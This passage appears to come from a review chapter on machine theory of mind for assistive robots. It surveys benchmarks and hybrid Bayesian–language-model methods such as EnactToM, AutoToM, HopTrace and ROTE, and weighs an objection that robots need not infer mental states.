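A robot also has to use what it works out about people, for example by telling someone a fact she lacks before she needs it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated 3D household, where small teams of language-model agents have to move objects and open or close furniture. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, knows some facts the others don't, and can send only a few messages. At the end of each run, the researchers also ask the agents what their partners know.

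They kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the private information, so that failures would reflect poor coordination more than trouble with moving around. The table shows average scores for four of the seven models they tested:

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions right, standard | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions right, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
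| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although they answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know without being able to use it.

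That conclusion fits the hard tasks better than the standard ones, where both Gemini models did better on the tasks than on the questions. The hard tasks are also hard by design, because the program that wrote them worked mainly from examples that leading models had failed. Together, the two sets show that a model's score on belief questions poorly predicts how well it will work with a partner. All four models in the table did better on the questions and worse on the tasks in the hard set than in the standard set.

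The researchers examined 40 failures by hand and found that 37 were breakdowns in coordination. In seven, an agent had a fact its partner needed but shared it only after the partner had guessed wrong. In eight, an agent did its own part, such as opening a fridge, but never made sure the teammate who needed to know found out. Another agent repeatedly asked its partner to do something in a room the partner could not enter.

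These partners were language models, whereas a person might have asked what was going on. The results date from May 2026, so newer models may do better. But a robot would have the same fault if it knew where the spare coffee was and didn't tell its user until she had come back from the shop, no matter how well it answered questions about her beliefs.

### Letting Bayes' rule weigh the language model's guesses

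A language model that answers directly has to generate possible explanations, judge how well each one fits and combine the evidence, all in one stretch of text. In hybrid systems, the language model generates the explanations and estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each, and an ordinary program applies Bayes' rule. CLIPS, which interprets instructions in the puzzle with the coloured keys, already used a language model to judge phrasing, but its designers supplied the list of goals and the planner by hand.

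Suppose someone opens the cupboard with the spare coffee and closes it again. A language model might generate two explanations, that she is showing the robot where the coffee is or that she is just making a drink. Suppose it also estimates that she would open and close the cupboard 30% of the time in the first case and 2% of the time in the second. If the robot starts with a 10% probability that she is teaching, that probability rises to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.018) = 62.5%. The arithmetic is reliable, but the language model's estimates may be wrong. If the 2% should have been 6%, the right answer would be only 36%.

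Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, tested this design on a story in which someone walks past a Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, sees that the Japanese one is closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The natural conclusion is that this person likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. The hybrid gave this hypothesis, one of 20, a probability of 48.4%, while GPT-4o, the language model inside the hybrid, gave it 1.2% when asked directly.

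The next test used a benchmark about people searching an apartment for objects. On questions about the person's goal, the hybrid with GPT-4 scored 67.5%, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. The gain was very uneven. When the person had just updated a belief, the hybrid scored 80.4% and GPT-4 alone only 2.7%. The hybrid helped least when the person held a false belief, which is the kind of case psychologists designed the false-belief task to test. There it scored 46.6%, compared with 42.7% for GPT-4 alone and 76.7% for people.

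Another of their examples is closer to value learning. Carol wants to book a restaurant for a colleague, Alice, and has seen her choose food four times. Three of those times Alice had little choice, because she was ill or the food she liked wasn't available. The hybrid gave a combined probability of 37.1% to the two hypotheses that matched her real tastes, Thai and Indian food. When prompted directly, GPT-4o gave them 4.7% and mostly concluded that Alice liked plain or comforting food. The hybrid did better because it estimated what Alice would have done in each situation for each possible taste. Her eating soup is no evidence about her tastes if she would have eaten it whatever they were.

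Gelpí and colleagues fixed the structure of their model in advance. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, also automate the choice of what to include in the model, such as the person's goal, her beliefs or what she has seen. AutoToM starts with a small model and scores it by

utility = −(uncertainty about the answer) − α × (number of hidden mental variables)

where uncertainty is the entropy of the answer. If the score is too low, AutoToM adds whichever variable improves it most, and if that isn't enough, it looks further back in time.

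In one of AutoToM's test stories, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them, and Kavya starts making a bouquet with them. AutoToM's first model includes the state of the roses, what Kavya saw and what she believes. These variables don't show whether she noticed the damage, so the model assigns only a 50% probability to her thinking the roses are fresh. AutoToM then adds her goal and her action. A florist who wants to make a beautiful bouquet would not knowingly use damaged roses, so her using them is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

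AutoToM can answer questions about what one person thinks another believes by building an interactive POMDP, a framework in which one agent's model contains another's. With GPT-4o, it correctly answered 80.9% of the questions in five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. A version with hand-specified model structures scored 82.7%, so having an expert decide what the model should contain adds little on tests like these.

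These comparisons use GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer language models need less help. AutoToM with GPT-4o scored 72.5% on Hi-ToM. In You and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Sol scored 80.3% with step-by-step reasoning alone, though the two studies may have scored the questions differently.

Explicit structure still helped the 2026 models on harder questions. You et al. built a system called HopTrace, in which the language model reads a story once and records who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it. A short program then looks up the event that settles each layer of a question. With extended thinking on, the four models averaged 83.2% on fourth-order questions and 85.8% on fifth-order ones using HopTrace, which was 23 and 28 points higher than without it. On 90 of the questions, HopTrace was right 73.1% of the time with the models' own records and every time with correct ones, so the remaining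 errors came from reading the story. HopTrace handles only definite beliefs, so it cannot represent a robot that is 60% sure its user saw it open the drawer.

### Networks that shorten the search

Another way to speed up nested inference is to do most of the computation in advance. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) trains networks on simulated behaviour to guess which hypotheses are worth checking. The system then checks only those, using the same planning and probability calculations as before. This is called amortised inference because the computation used in training is spread over every later use.

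In the first test, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks next to each other, and Bob wants either to help or to hinder her. An observer has to infer Bob's intention from what they both do. There are 45 pairs of blocks and two intentions, so a full calculation compares 90 hypotheses. The observer also has to infer what Bob thinks Alice wants, since carrying a block away hinders her only if she needs it. Checking six hypotheses shortlisted by the trained network was about as accurate as checking all 90, even though the network's first guess about Alice's goal was right only 17% of the time.

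The second test simulated drivers at a junction, some of whom could not see each other. A driver who realises that another driver hasn't noticed her should honk. The amortised system predicted the drivers' actions about as well as a full calculation while checking 9 hypotheses instead of 72. Jha and colleagues also trained a network to predict each car's next action directly, without nested reasoning, but it never predicted a honk correctly.

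Nested reasoning did better in that comparison, but the simulated drivers chose their actions by nested reasoning, so a model with the same structure had an advantage. The tests also stopped at second-order inference.

Other networks skip the search. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses one in the team cooking game Overcooked to estimate the probability of each of a fixed set of intentions, such as picking up an onion. This is fast, but designers have to list the intentions and label examples of them. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) reports that a network trained only on first-order tasks showed some ability to handle higher orders. If that holds in richer settings, designers may not need to train a separate network for each level.

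### People as short programs

Much of what people do is routine. Someone who always feeds the cat, fills the kettle and then opens the curtains is easy to predict without asking what she believes. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, build on this with a system called ROTE. A language model watches someone for a while and writes about 30 short Python programs that might produce the same behaviour. Bayes' rule then weighs the programs by how well they predict the person's actions:

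P(program | actions) ∝ P(program) × Π P(action | program, situation)

Each program predicts one action at a time. The predicted action gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.02. One mistake therefore lowers a program's weight by a factor of 45 relative to a program that predicted correctly.

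Ten people acted out routines on a grid, such as patrolling the edge or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, ROTE predicted about 30–33% of their next several moves, depending on the prompt. The best language model asked directly predicted 17.6% and AutoToM 15.6%, both close to the 16.7% expected from random guessing. In a household simulator where language models acted as agents doing chores, ROTE predicted 53.7% of next actions, compared with 33.3% for the best model asked directly and 5.0% for AutoToM.

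The three language models in these tests were small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, and AutoToM scored zero with two of them. It had done far better with GPT-4o on different tasks, so the zero scores may mainly show that AutoToM needs a capable language model. ROTE's advantage with small models still matters for a robot that has to run its software on board.

ROTE predicted people's next moves about as accurately as human observers did. It did better on some repetitive routines, such as moving in an L-shape, but the human observers did much better when the player was pursuing a goal. Goal-directed behaviour is more important for value learning. The program "pick up the toy, then put it on a chair" may predict tomorrow's tidying perfectly, but the robot can't learn from it whether the person wants the toys on chairs or just off the floor. The robot needs to know this once the chairs are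 full.

### The objection that robots need not read minds

The success of programs and next-word predictors lends some support to a more basic objection. Jung, whose *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* appeared in 2026, argues that roboticists have relied too heavily on the idea that understanding people means working out what is in their heads. He attributes three assumptions to this approach:

- **Inside-out:** hidden mental states cause behaviour and give it its meaning.
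- **Mentalizing:** an observer can understand behaviour only by inferring those states.
- **Sufficiency:** the behaviour and its context contain everything the observer needs, so it doesn't have to take part.

Jung rejects all three as a general account of social life. He draws on conversation analysis, which studies how people make sense to each other turn by turn. On this view, the meaning of an action isn't settled until someone responds to it. A hand raised in a corridor becomes a greeting when the other person waves back, but it might have become a request to stop if they had stopped and waited. People also say "thank you" because the situation calls for it, whether or not they feel grateful.

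If this is right, a robot that watches, infers and then acts is solving the wrong problem. Jung wants robots to treat their own actions as probes, see how people respond, and repair misunderstandings as they arise. He also points to language models, which he says produce sensible replies without inferring mental states. He credits theory of mind with major advances but expects robots built on it to reach a plateau.

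The objection is strong against standard IRL, where the robot learns by watching someone who ignores it. It is weaker against assistance games, where the robot takes part and the meaning of a person's action already depends on how the robot responds. In the soup and salad example, waiting means "soup" only if the robot will purée the tomatoes when the person waits. A robot that asks a question, or starts a task to see whether its user objects, also uses its actions to probe the user's intent.

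It is also unclear whether language models answer without tracking mental states. You et al. hid parts of a story from Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B while the models answered questions about it. Correct answers became much less likely when the hidden paragraph contained the event that determined the belief in question, so a system that predicts the next word can still depend on who saw what.

The best reply, though, is that value learning often has to guide a robot when nobody is there to respond. A robot ordering groceries for next week can't hold up a packet of coffee and see how its user reacts. It needs an estimate of what she wants that lasts beyond the conversation. Cuzzolin suggests that a model of minds may also help in rare situations that past behaviour doesn't cover, but he admits this is uncertain because a robot would have to learn its theory of people from the same limited observations.

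This reply answers only part of the objection. In nearly all the models in this field, the person has a fixed θ before the interaction starts. But someone who says "maybe something warm?" may not have a drink in mind yet, and her preference may form only when the robot offers soup. A robot that treats her words as evidence of an existing choice has then misunderstood her, even if she likes the soup.

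### What an explicit model adds and what it costs

An explicit model gives the robot a probability for each explanation, which it can use to decide whether to act or ask. In one episode with Alice and Bob, Bob walks towards a block that Alice needs, and he might be about to bring it to her or take it away. The amortised system's estimate of his intention became less certain at that point, then more certain again when he carried the block off. The system's probabilities also came closer to those of the full calculation as it checked more hypotheses. But the full calculation rests on the same assumptions about Alice and Bob, so this agreement doesn't show that the probabilities would be right for real people.

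Doing the arithmetic outside the language model also makes it more reliable. In Gelpí and colleagues' restaurant tests, when a program applied Bayes' rule to the language models' estimates, the results correlated with the ideal answer for all seven models. When the models did this step themselves, only the three strongest gave results that correlated with it.

The other benefit is that people can inspect the assumptions. If HopTrace gives a wrong answer, its user can see which event the answer was based on and find the mistaken record. An engineer can read ROTE's programs, or notice that a robot's list of goals doesn't include keeping the cup upright. A language model's written reasoning is readable too, but its answer doesn't necessarily depend on that reasoning the way a calculation depends on its inputs. Hybrids can be only partly inspected, because their likelihoods still come from a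 language model and nobody can see how it arrived at them.

The main drawback of using language models for this reasoning is the computation it takes. You et al. compared HopTrace with two methods that call a language model repeatedly to follow each person's beliefs. Those methods used about 86,000 and 165,000 tokens per story and took between 4 and 21 minutes. HopTrace used about 4,200 tokens but still took between 4 seconds and more than 3 minutes, depending on the model, which is too long when someone is holding out a hand for a mug. AutoToM also needs several calls for each question.

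Reusing programs takes less computation, because ROTE can rerun those it has already written without calling the language model. Jha and colleagues suggest that a system could learn to choose how much structure each situation needs. A kitchen robot might then follow its user's routine on an ordinary morning, and infer what she believes and wants only when she does something unexpected, like opening a cupboard and closing it again.
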